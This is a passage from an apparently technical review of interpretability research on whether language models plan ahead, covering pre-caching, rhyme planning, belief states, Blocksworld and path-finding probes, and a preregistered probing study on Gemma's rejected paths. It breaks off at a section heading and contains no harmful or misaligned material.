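The debate about pre-caching grew out of experiments like *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The team tested how much a single hidden state in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. Their best method was a form of activation patching. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The team transplanted the hidden state at "in" to the last position of an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model now favored "New York City". Generic prompts worked poorly, so the team trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors to draw out as much information about the later tokens as possible.

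With the trained prompt, the prediction for the token after next matched GPT-J's own in more than 48% of cases. A bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before it, matched in 20.1%. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, whereas for the next token it was highest in the last layer.

Two features of the design make the task easier than it sounds. The team sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. They also supplied the tokens in between, so the model had already received "New" when the transplanted state had to produce "York". Linear maps that used only the hidden state were right between 12 and 30% of the time in the middle layer, depending on the type of token. The bigram baseline is also weak. It doesn't use the preceding context, which averaged more than 500 tokens, so a hidden state that recorded only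 the topic of the text could beat it. Future Lens therefore established that single hidden states contain information about later tokens, but it didn't show whether the model had stored that information to help predict them.

### Training without regard for the future

Wu and colleagues designed an experiment to find out. They began with a task that demands pre-caching. At each step the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is on with probability p, and it has to output

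$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.$$

The answer is the present number when the switch is off, and the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. A small two-layer network can hardly compute ten sines at once. The task becomes easy if the network computes and stores one sine at each position, then adds up the stored sines when the switch comes on. The sine computed at each position is useless for the answer at that position.

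Ordinary training produced this solution. A linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ at position n after the first layer. The probe can't have computed the sine from $x_n$, since the two have almost no linear correlation. Even at p = 0.01, the network learned to store the sines, though about 90% of them ($0.99^{10}$) never contribute to any answer.

The team then trained the same network myopically, by deleting every gradient term with j > i. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but their errors no longer affect what those states contain. At p = 0.3 the scaled error rose from 0.003 to 1.03, not far below the 1.26 a network would get by always answering zero.

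On ordinary text, myopic training reduced performance much less. The team trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch both ways. The score is the average penalty for giving the true next token a low probability, so lower is better.

| Version of GPT-2 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

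Access to earlier positions improves the ordinary model's score by 2.05 points. The myopic model gets 94% of that improvement, even though training never adapted its hidden states to help with later predictions. In a further test, a new network read the ordinary model's stored hidden states for earlier positions and was trained only to improve its own next-token predictions. It scored 3.26, so ordinary GPT-2 seems to lose almost no accuracy on the next token by helping to predict later ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models.

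The team compared ordinary and myopic training in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the myopic versions fell further behind as model size increased. Part of this gap may reflect how much the larger models had to unlearn, because all the models had already gone through ordinary training before the team continued it in one way or the other.

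Rofin and colleagues found a far larger gap in four-layer models trained on simple children's stories. The penalty was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without, a difference six times that in GPT-2. The figures aren't directly comparable because the networks, texts and vocabularies differ, but they show that the gap from myopic training isn't always small, even for simple prose. Probes read parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model, but the record of how far into the story a passage lay did depend on pre-caching.

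### Which features a future-token predictor uses

Retraining a large model myopically is expensive, so for Gemma 2, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues devised a measure that needs only the finished network. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, or features, chosen from thousands. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as legal prohibitions or the article "An". For each feature, the team found texts where it was most active, set it to zero at that position i, and recorded how much the model's prediction for each following token changed. With $d_j$ for the change in the prediction of token j, the measure is

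$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}.$$

A feature with a low Q matters mainly for the next token, and one with a high Q mainly for later tokens. The feature for "An" has a Q of 0.011. The highest value, above 13,000, belongs to a feature for class and method definitions in code. Under some approximations, Q estimates the ratio of pre-caching to direct influence on the feature, but only for a network close to its final form, not over all of training.

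The team also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one from a Gemma hidden state, and measured how strongly the maps relied on each feature's direction. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, the maps should rely most on features with a high Q. But reliance correlated negatively with Q at every distance, so features that help predict the next token contributed more to predicting later tokens than features whose effects come later. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since the maps succeed mostly by reusing what the model computed to predict the next token.

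The result explains much of what a linear probe for future tokens picks up, and it is a reason for caution about all such probes. It is weaker evidence about whether the model prepares for the future. A linear map trained on general text will favor features that help often, such as topic and style, over one that matters only in class definitions. Q is also a ratio, so a feature with modest later effects can score high if its effect on the next token is tiny. And a negative correlation over 14,565 features is compatible with a few hundred that exist entirely for later use. Such averages are a poor way to find a specialized mechanism, which is why rhyme has attracted so much attention.

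### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids getting stuck for a rhyme by choosing candidates before it writes the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The team analyzed the model with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but describes the network's computations, as well as its hidden states, in terms of features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

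The team then suppressed the features for the planned words "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, testing one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. When the model wrote the whole line again under such interventions, the earlier words also changed to lead up to the new ending. In 25 other poems, adding a planned word at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan.

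*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two causal conditions. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce a context that suits it (backward planning). Decodability meets neither condition. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though the model plans nothing. Forward planning alone isn't enough either. After "The capital of Texas", a representation of "Austin" may cause that word to appear two tokens later, but the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital was called. Only backward planning counts as look-ahead as defined earlier, because it is the only one in which the later word determines the present one.

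Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen-3, a family of open models, with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an", and "an" is right only if "accountant" follows. The model with 14 billion parameters usually chose correctly, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always wrote "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five corrected many of the wrong answers. Multiplying the activity of random features did not help. In these sentences, the planned noun comes only one word after the article.

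Couplets were harder for the models. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the larger models completed more than half with a rhyme. These models often represented the rhyme before producing it, but there was little sign that this representation affected the words leading up to the rhyme.

Other attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result in open models have mostly found something weaker. Maar and colleagues (2026, *What's the plan?*) steered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by adding the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, such as "pain" and "sick". Adding it around the end of the first line could change the rhyme of the second. This meets the test for forward planning, but there is a simpler explanation. The end of the first line contains the sound the model has to match, so the intervention may work like a change of input.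 A model that selected the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, using the sound from the first, would respond in the same way.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found evidence that most open models look back in this way. They probed and patched models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In all three families, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models. But patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information, while the others continued to use the last word of the first line. Belinkov had warned that a probe can detect information a model doesn't use, as happened at the line break in these other models.

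In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The intervention worked at a single position, as in Claude, but that position was almost always the last one before the rhyming word. The effect was strong enough to change the text in two of the seven combinations of model and transcoder. When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the model compose the whole line, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. This experiment used features that push directly toward a given word, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin therefore also replaced everything the model computed at the line break, at every layer, with the values from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. That changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared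 with 4 without the intervention.

Jacopin thinks this limits the original finding but doesn't refute it, and that seems right. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes is strong because the planned word controls the words before it. Among open models, only Gemma-3-27B has shown a comparable reliance on the line break. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original test on Claude, and the failures in small models are weak evidence about much larger ones.

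### Belief states

A separate line of research starts from a theory of what a perfect predictor would have to remember. Two pasts are equivalent for prediction if they give every possible future the same probability. A perfect predictor can ignore the difference between equivalent pasts, but it must distinguish pasts that aren't equivalent, or it will eventually make a wrong prediction from one of them.

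A simple example is a source that prints 0s and 1s but never two 1s in a row. After a 0, it prints either digit with equal probability. Once the last digit is known, earlier ones don't help predict later digits. If $p_k$ is the probability of a 1 $k$ steps from now, then $p_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_k)$, because a 1 can only follow a 0, and does so half the time.

| Last digit | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
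|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If a predictor's hidden states encode the last digit, they contain all the information needed for the whole table. A probe on those states could forecast the digit four steps ahead as accurately as possible, even if the predictor has computed nothing beyond the next step. As k grows, both rows approach 1/3, so past digits become less useful for prediction.

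Usually the tokens don't fully reveal the state of the source. An ideal observer then holds a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state given the tokens so far. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai et al., 2024) tested whether transformers learn these beliefs. One of the sources, Mess3, has three states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Every new token moves the point, and the reachable points form a fractal. After training a transformer on the tokens alone, the researchers fitted a linear map from its hidden states to the triangle. The mapped hidden states closely reproduced the fractal.

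Another source used by Shai and colleagues shows the connection with the future more clearly. It repeats blocks of three digits. The first two are coin tosses, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first toss doesn't help predict the second digit, but together with the second it determines the third. Shai and colleagues could still read the belief states linearly, including distinctions that don't affect the next prediction but do affect the one after it.

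Such a result looks like pre-caching, but a transformer doesn't strictly need to keep the toss in its later hidden states, because it can attend to the toss token directly. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, one of several 2026 follow-ups to this work, gives an example where pre-caching can't be the explanation. The models predicted the moves of a random walker that had to return to its starting square after exactly 20 steps. At three squares, obstacles meant the walker could only move up or down, with the same probabilities at each square, though its later options differed. The hidden states still differed between the three squares. Across the models tested, the walker's average displacement per step and the time elapsed accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in hidden states right after the attention operation.

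Some of these models had only one layer, so the hidden state that attention produces is never passed to later positions, and the network could not have stored the walker's position there for later use. It seems to have computed the position because averaging the moves so far takes little computation and is a first step toward the next prediction at other squares. This would be circuit sharing as Rofin and colleagues define it.

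Belief-state experiments give a principled reason to expect sequence models to represent their environment in more detail than the next token requires. But they are limited evidence about future states, because a belief state summarizes the past, and everything it implies about the future follows from the present state and the rules of the source. For the walker, someone who knows the true position and time can forecast every later position as well as the best possible predictor, so the gain over the present, $G_k$, is zero.

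### From future words to future states

Evidence about future words also doesn't carry over directly to future environment states, because a model can encode either one without the other. Suppose a hidden state in the Karel model encodes that the operation after next will be `move`. That isn't enough to work out where the robot will be, which also depends on its present square, its direction and any obstacles. Conversely, a hidden state might encode that the robot will end up one square north and one square east without encoding the order of the moves, since many sequences of actions can lead to the same state.

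This requires a stricter comparison than $G_k$, whose baseline receives only the next action. To show that a model represents the outcome itself, a probe would have to outperform a predictor that also receives any later actions that can be decoded from the hidden states and applies the rules to them.

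## Block-stacking and path-finding problems given as text

When a language model reads a description of a small world and writes a plan for it, the model could encode both the upcoming words of the plan and the states that the plan would produce. An ordinary program can check the plan and compute every state along the way. But the prompt usually includes the final state, as in the Karel experiment, so information from the prompt may explain why a probe can predict later steps.

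### Later moves in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a standard exercise in AI planning. The planner has to rearrange piles of colored blocks on a table into a set of goal piles, moving one block at a time. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, used it to test whether a language model considers only its next move or also later ones. Their prompt contains the rules, the starting piles, the goal piles and a plan with gaps. In the paper's example, white starts on gray, gray on red and red on blue, while black and green stand alone. The goal is gray on black, red on blue, and green and white alone. The model fills the gaps, italicized here, one at a time: pick up *white*, stack white on top of *the table*, pick up *gray*, stack gray on top of *black*. Each gap counts as a step, so a six-step plan makes three moves.

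The team fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on 567 problems. The models then completed 61% and 63% of the six-step plans with six blocks. The team took 400 problems that the models had solved, fed in the correct plans step by step, trained probes on 320 of the problems, and tested the probes on the other 80.

Some probes predicted what currently lay directly above and below each block. Their accuracy rose through the layers and fell as the plan went on. Other probes predicted the answers at later steps. A probe on the hidden states at step 1 predicted the answer at step 6 with an accuracy of 0.51, and predictions of step 6 improved as the plan approached it. Men and colleagues conclude that the models encode a few decisions in advance.

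Random guessing, which would score about 0.15, is too weak a baseline. Every test problem has exactly one optimal plan, so the start and goal piles determine all six answers, which are easy to work out. In the example, comparing the two lists shows that only white and gray end up somewhere new, white on the table and gray on black. White has to move first because it sits on gray. If three blocks each move once, to different places, a reader who spots them and guesses the order will get the last answer right a third of the time. Noticing which block sits on which would raise that rate. The probe's accuracy of 0.51 may reflect only these simple comparisons. It is also the highest accuracy the probe reached, and with 80 test problems its margin of error is about 11 points.

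The improvement toward step 6 has a similar explanation. By step 5, the text contains the first two moves and the name of the last block to move. The answer at step 6 is whatever lies under that block in the goal piles. Men and colleagues report no probe on the raw prompt or on an untrained network, so nobody knows how well their probes would do without the trained model's computation. They also probed only for later decisions, not later block positions.

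They ran a causal test by setting the attention keys of the colors in earlier steps to zero in every layer, then restoring them one step at a time. Keys are the numbers that determine how strongly later positions attend to a token. Restoring step 2 raised the probability of the correct answer at step 6 by 0.24, which the team takes as causal proof of look-ahead.

The test shows that the model uses earlier steps. Even a model that considers only its next move needs them, because the current positions of the blocks depend on them. Without the record that white has moved to the table, it couldn't determine that gray is free. A test of look-ahead would have to change what the model represents about step 6 and check whether its choice at step 1 changes. In another analysis, the team found that the models used the goal piles at every step, and otherwise relied mainly on recent steps. A model that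 looks up each answer in the goal would be expected to show the same pattern.

### What a planner needs to represent

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, point out that filling gaps is much easier than planning. They fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write whole plans for three to five blocks, and 97 to 100% of its plans reached the goal. Linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether a possible next action was allowed and whether the robot arm was empty. They were much less accurate at predicting which block sat on which, although those facts define the arrangement. Emami and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a statement that one block sits on another is rarely true.

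They also found that a model can plan badly even when probes can read useful information from it. Models trained on random sequences of allowed actions reached no goals in problems with six to ten blocks, yet probes could still identify the allowed actions well.

A good planner may not need to know the whole arrangement. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) makes this precise with the theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning. An abstraction φ is a rule for dropping details from a state. For example, it might keep the number of objects in each box but drop which objects they are. The counts are enough to answer questions about numbers, but if someone then moves the key to Box C, you can't tell from the counts alone which box now has one object fewer.

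Abstractions differ in what two states must have in common before φ may treat them as the same, $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$:

- **Dynamics:** every action brings the same reward and leads to the same simplified next states with the same probabilities. This is enough to predict every later simplified state, whatever the agent does.
- **Action values:** $Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a)$ for every action a, where $Q^*$ is the total future reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. This is enough to compare the long-run cost of actions, but not to predict what the world will look like.
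- **Best action:** $\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$, where $\pi^*$ gives the optimal next action. This is enough to act well now and nothing else.

The legal moves in Othello reveal most of the board, so a model that has learned only to pick legal moves will encode most of the board. Li, Cao and Cheung therefore designed a task that separates the information needed to choose a move from the full state. An agent stands at one of several containers in a row, and the prompt describes where the objects are and where they should be. The agent can step left or right, pick up an object or put one down.

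The table shows results for Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The recovery rate is a probe's score on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 2% of the problems when given two worked examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it solved 92%.

| Fact | Enough or needed for | Recovery before | Recovery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current contents of every container | dynamics | 8.1 | 8.6 |
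| Agent's position | dynamics, action values | 59.0 | 98.9 |
| Objects within reach | action values | 54.4 | 95.4 |
| Containers still to visit, in order | action values | 9.6 | 59.5 |
| Next object to handle | action values, best action | 32.5 | 83.1 |
| Direction of that object | best action | 46.3 | 92.0 |

After fine-tuning, probes recovered facts that help to choose actions much better, but how well they recovered what every container holds hardly changed. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that successful models keep a goal-oriented abstraction and drop the information needed to predict later states. They also made a version of the task in which the objects' colors matter, by adding an action that paints them. Probes on a model trained on that version could partly recover whether a nearby object still had the wrong color, but almost never its actual color.

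This conclusion applies to the hidden state at the last position, from which the model chooses its next word. When the probe received hidden states from the positions where the text mentions an object, the recovery rate for container contents rose to about 96 in a fine-tuned Llama 2. The model can use attention to get the information from those positions.

The containers still to visit are the closest thing in the table to a future state, since they describe where the agent will go. Fine-tuning raised their recovery rate from 10 to 60 with the same kind of prompt and probe. This is better evidence than a single score on a fine-tuned model, because it shows that the probe did not simply compute the route from information that was equally accessible before fine-tuning. But the average includes the next stop, which the model needs immediately. To choose that stop, the model also has to compare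 the current and desired situations, and the result could help a nonlinear probe work out the rest of the route.

### Compressing hidden states into codes

Probes learn from labeled answers, so they can always do some of the work themselves. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid labels by training an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a bottleneck and tries to reconstruct it. Their method has four steps:

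1. Run the language model on many prompts and save the prompt's hidden states from the layers below the last.
2. Train the autoencoder to replace this whole collection with one entry from a list of 256 vectors. The number of the entry is the prompt's code, $Z_H$.
3. Train another autoencoder to do the same for the last-layer hidden state from which the model picks each later token, using a list of 64 vectors. For the token picked τ steps later, this gives the code $Z_\tau$.
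4. Count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute their mutual information.

$$I(Z_H; Z_\tau) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The team divides each value by the largest in the same experiment, so only comparisons within an experiment are meaningful. In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, the codes ranked the cases correctly.

The team trained small models from scratch on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models continued strings of symbols that followed a formal grammar. The shared information dropped to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens ahead. In the second, a model read a shuffled list of connections between numbered nodes and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Short paths had two nodes in between and long ones had four. The prompt's code remained informative about later nodes, and on short paths it was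 more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a comparable dependence on the task in models that write out their reasoning. A probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but predictions reached further only in tasks with regular patterns.

If a model always emits its most probable token, the prompt's hidden states completely determine every later hidden state, at any distance, so the decline on grammar strings does not mark the point where the prompt's influence ends. The decline is only in the information that survives the autoencoder's compression. For short paths, an average of 591,360 numbers becomes one of 256 codes, or at most 8 bits, and the typical reconstruction error is 75% of the size of the original. The autoencoder keeps whatever varies most across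 prompts, whether or not the model uses it. A low value is therefore not evidence that a model lacks information about the future.

The high value for the second intermediate node also has a fairly simple explanation. Node 2 has exactly two neighbors in these graphs, one on each correct path, so looking it up in the list leaves only two candidates for the node before it. Node 1, by contrast, has at least four neighbors on short-path problems. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also point to the lower uncertainty near the goal and suggest that the model works backward from the goal.

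### A path task that requires look-ahead

Correct answers alone can establish look-ahead, without a probe. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses graphs in which several branches of equal length extend from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and gives the node at the end of one branch as the target. The model has to name the first node on that branch without writing anything else. All branches look alike near the center, so a model can beat random guessing only by tracing the connections between the center and the target. Xu and colleagues chose this task partly because simple heuristics can do quite well on Blocksworld.

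Each model trained on branches of a single length, with feedback only on the final answer. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve branches of three nodes but not four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved branches of five. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) solved branches of seven with its written reasoning switched off and only a few examples in the prompt. Models that had learned five-node branches could sometimes solve longer ones, up to eight nodes.

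On solved problems with three or more branches, the small transformer's attention concentrated on the correct branch, moving from the target toward the center through the layers. The larger models' mistakes are consistent with this. When branches were too long for them, they usually named a node on the correct branch, as if they had stopped tracing too early. These models compute later parts of the path before they produce the first step, and those later nodes help determine that step. This meets the definition of look-ahead, although the prompt contains every node and the model only has to connect them.

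### Information about unused paths

Each of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' path problems has two correct answers with no intermediate nodes in common. The model writes one of them, and the team asks whether its hidden states also contain information about the other, a property they call branch awareness. For comparison, each graph contains at least one decoy, a path of the same length that starts at node 1 but ends somewhere other than node 2. For problems that the model solved, they calculated

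$$\frac{I(Z_H; Z_{\text{alt}})}{I(Z_H; Z_{\text{decoy}})},$$

where $Z_{\text{alt}}$ represents the correct path that the model did not write and $Z_{\text{decoy}}$ the decoy. They compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training, in which extra output layers also learn to predict the token after next.

| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
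| Next-token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the prompt's code contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. Both paths are in the prompt and the autoencoder never learned which was correct, so the difference must come from how the language model processed them. This is reasonable evidence that the model treats the unused path differently from a dead end.

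The size of the ratios is harder to interpret. A ratio of 7.60 could come from 0.76 bits against 0.10, or from amounts a hundred times smaller. The ratios for short and long paths also aren't comparable, because the team compressed each short path into one of 512 codes but measured the information about each node in long paths separately and averaged the results. The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 may partly reflect this change of method, so it doesn't establish that awareness of alternatives fades on longer paths. Multi-token training gave the lower ratio on short paths and the higher one on long paths, and the team reports no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

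Unlike the unused path, the decoys never reach the goal. A model that begins by looking up the goal, node 2, will find both of its neighbors, one on the path it later writes and one on the unused path. A short path has only two intermediate nodes, so a record of the neighbor on the unused path could raise the ratio considerably, even if the model never followed that path back to the start or compared the two paths. The team also did not alter the hidden states to test whether information about the unused path affects the answer.

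A fairer decoy would reach the goal, but by a route too long to count as correct. A more direct test would use pairs of problems that differ only in where an unchosen branch leads.

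## Paths the model does not choose

In experiments published in November 2026, Sion used pairs of this kind to test whether a language model that has to pick one of two routes encodes the states along the route it rejects. The rejected route leads to a lower reward, whereas the unused paths in the experiments of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues were also correct answers.

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 2007, Johnson and Redish recorded cells in the hippocampus of rats approaching a difficult fork in a maze. The position decoded from the cells briefly moved ahead of the animal, sometimes along one route and then along the other. Later recordings make it less certain that the rat was comparing its options. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* reports that such sweeps were too stereotyped in foraging rats to fit navigation toward a goal. On narrow tracks,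 the decoded direction pointed to the sides, where the rats had never been.

It is useful to probe for states on a path the model rejects. A probe may predict states on the chosen path from the chosen action alone, but at first sight that action isn't enough to predict states on the rejected path.

### The task and the sealed test

Each problem, or world, is a small graph. Two first actions, A and B, lead into separate branches, and each branch passes through several states with arbitrary names before ending in a reward. The prompt lists the transitions and rewards, and the model has to answer with the letter of the better action. Sion counts the higher-scoring of the two letters as the model's choice, even if another word scored higher than both. A separate program computes the best action and every state on both branches.

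A failed probe would mean little if the model were guessing, so Sion first screened models on graphs with two steps per branch, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 56%, Qwen3-32B 61% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct 55%, so Sion excluded all three. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model with 60 layers, solved all 40 screening problems. In a further check, it solved 60 out of 60 problems with two steps per branch and 48 out of 60 with four.

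Gemma did this without written reasoning. According to Google DeepMind's documentation page *Gemma 4 31B*, switching reasoning off leaves an empty reasoning block before the answer. Sion saved the hidden state at the marker that closes this block, the last position before the answer.

The first target was the final state of the unchosen branch. An audit of 300 pilot worlds showed that this was always the state with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a reader could find it by looking for the smallest number. Sion replaced it with the second state on the unchosen branch of four-step graphs. A reader can still find that state by working backward from the lowest reward, but this takes more steps.

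A probe with a fixed list of answers wouldn't work here, because the names change from graph to graph. The probe instead scores how well each candidate name c matches the hidden state z:

$$s(c \mid z) = z^\top U V^\top e(c).$$

Here $e(c)$ is the vector that Gemma assigns to the name before any processing, averaged over the name's tokens. The probe learns the matrices U and V, which reduce z and $e(c)$ to eight numbers each, and picks the highest-scoring of six candidate names, three from each branch.

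Sion scored the probe on pairs of worlds with the same best action but different unchosen branches. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right in both worlds, so independent guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 36, or 0.028. The preregistered criterion required the probe to beat four baselines, with the 95% confidence interval of each difference entirely above zero. Sion developed the probe and baselines on 4,800 worlds, froze them, then ran them once on another 4,800 sealed worlds. The sealed set yielded 293 pairs in which Gemma had chosen correctly in both worlds.

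| Predictor | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's hidden state | 0.020 |
| Probe on the average of the prompt's word vectors | 0.000 |
| Probe trained on permuted answers, best of three | 0.020 |
| Seven text features plus Gemma's choice of A or B | 0.195 |
| Probes for four other states, then a guess between the two names left | about 0.020 |

The probe got about 6 pairs right, and the text features with the observed choice about 57. The probe beat only the average of the word vectors, so it missed the criterion. The text baseline received no hidden states and didn't trace any path through the graph. Its success shows why guessing is a poor standard here: a probe that scored 0.15 would have done five times better than chance and still worse than a few surface features. (It isn't a pure input-only baseline, because it also receives Gemma's choice.)

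The development data had already suggested this outcome, with scores of 0.030 for the probe and 0.156 for the text features. Sion ran the sealed test anyway without changing the probe, as the preregistration required.

### A probe that could not read names

Sion then went back to the development data for an exploratory second stage, to find out why the probe had failed. The same kind of probe had to identify the first state on the chosen branch, whose name the prompt prints right next to the action. It did about as well as guessing, although a control that used the text found the name easily. However, a linear probe on the same hidden states recovered Gemma's choice with 97 to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer, and scored about 0.93 on the gap between the rewards.

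The original probe could not connect a hidden state with a name, whichever branch the name was on, so its failure on the unchosen branch is no evidence that Gemma lacks a representation of that branch. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that a negative probing result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the point where the probe reads. Even that conclusion would be too strong here, because an improved probe of the same general form soon did much better.

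Sion improved the probe by replacing the name vector $e(c)$ with the hidden state that Gemma computes when it processes the name as the destination of a rule. This vector can reflect everything in the prompt up to that point. The new probe identified the first chosen state with about 0.96 accuracy. For the second state on the unchosen branch, it reached up to 0.82 in single worlds and about 0.69 on pairs, where the original probe had scored 0.02 to 0.03.

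### Reconstruction by elimination

The 0.69 result does not show that Gemma encodes the path it rejects, because a probe could identify the states on that path by elimination. Suppose action A leads to Kel and then to Mur, action B leads to Tas and then to Pim, and Gemma chooses A. Only Mur and Pim are two steps from the start. If the hidden state encodes that the chosen path goes through Mur, but nothing about B, a probe can still identify Pim by recognizing which two names are at the second step and picking the one that isn't Mur.

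Sion built a control that predicts the second state on the chosen branch and then answers with the other name at that step. Its paired accuracy was 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the probe trained to read the unchosen state directly.

Because the probe could have used elimination, whether or not it did, even perfect accuracy on this target would not show that the hidden state contains anything about the rejected branch. More data would not have helped. Sion had written a protocol for a second confirmatory test but dropped it before generating the problems.

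In the four-node case, the chosen path can also determine the answer for the unchosen one, so the unchosen path does not rule out the explanation it seemed to exclude. This problem arises whenever there are exactly two possibilities and the model's choice identifies one of them. The graphs of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues are less exposed to it because they also contain a decoy path, which leaves at least two possibilities after the path the model wrote is ruled out.

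The new name vectors created a second difficulty, since they may themselves contain information about the graph. To measure how much, Sion trained controls that received the name vectors and the chosen letter but not the hidden state before the answer. A control with as many parameters as the probe scored 0.403 on pairs, while a simpler linear control scored 0.571. Using only the first control would have overstated the hidden state's contribution, because two predictors with the same number of parameters aren't necessarily equally good.

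### Matched worlds

The third stage changed the graphs. The first state on each branch now has two continuations of equal length, one of which reaches a reward while the other ends in a dead end. The probe has to pick out the continuation that reaches the reward. Sion made pairs of worlds in which two rules on the unchosen branch exchange their starting points. In the example, Tas would lead to both Pim and Rok:

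| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rules | Tas leads to Pim, Tas leads to Rok | Tas leads to Pim, Tas leads to Rok |
| Swapped rules | Pim leads to Sil, Rok leads to Dov | Rok leads to Sil, Pim leads to Dov |
| Correct answer | Pim | Rok |

In both worlds, Sil leads on to the reward and Dov to the dead end. The best action, the whole chosen branch, the list of names and how often each occurs are also the same. In early versions, names on the dead-end chain appeared less often than the others, so counting was enough to find the answer. Sion added states to that chain until the difference disappeared.

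Elimination no longer helps, because the two worlds have the same chosen path but different answers. The name vectors could still differ, but the late condition prevents this by putting the swapped rules after the places where Gemma processes Pim and Rok as destinations. Later tokens can't affect earlier hidden states, so the vectors for Pim and Rok can't depend on the swap. Sion checked 400 pairs and later another 600, and the vectors matched bit for bit.

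Now consider a decoder that receives only the chosen action, the candidate names and their vectors. All of these are the same in both worlds, so it must answer Pim with the same probability q in each. Pim is right in the first world and wrong in the second. If the decoder always answers Pim or Rok, its average accuracy is

$$\frac{q + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A decoder that sometimes gives another answer does worse. Researchers usually have to train a baseline and may underestimate it, as the control that scored 0.403 illustrates. The bound of 0.5 needs no training and applies to every decoder of this kind, however powerful. A probe that reliably beats this bound must be using information about the swap from the hidden state before the answer.

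That would support only the claim about content, not the claims about processing and guidance. Because the two prompts differ, the hidden state might contain a trace of the swapped rules themselves. Gemma might also work backward from the reward. As Sion points out, someone with the whole graph could name the right continuation in every world without simulating a walk along the rejected branch.

### Why 0.25 was the wrong chance level

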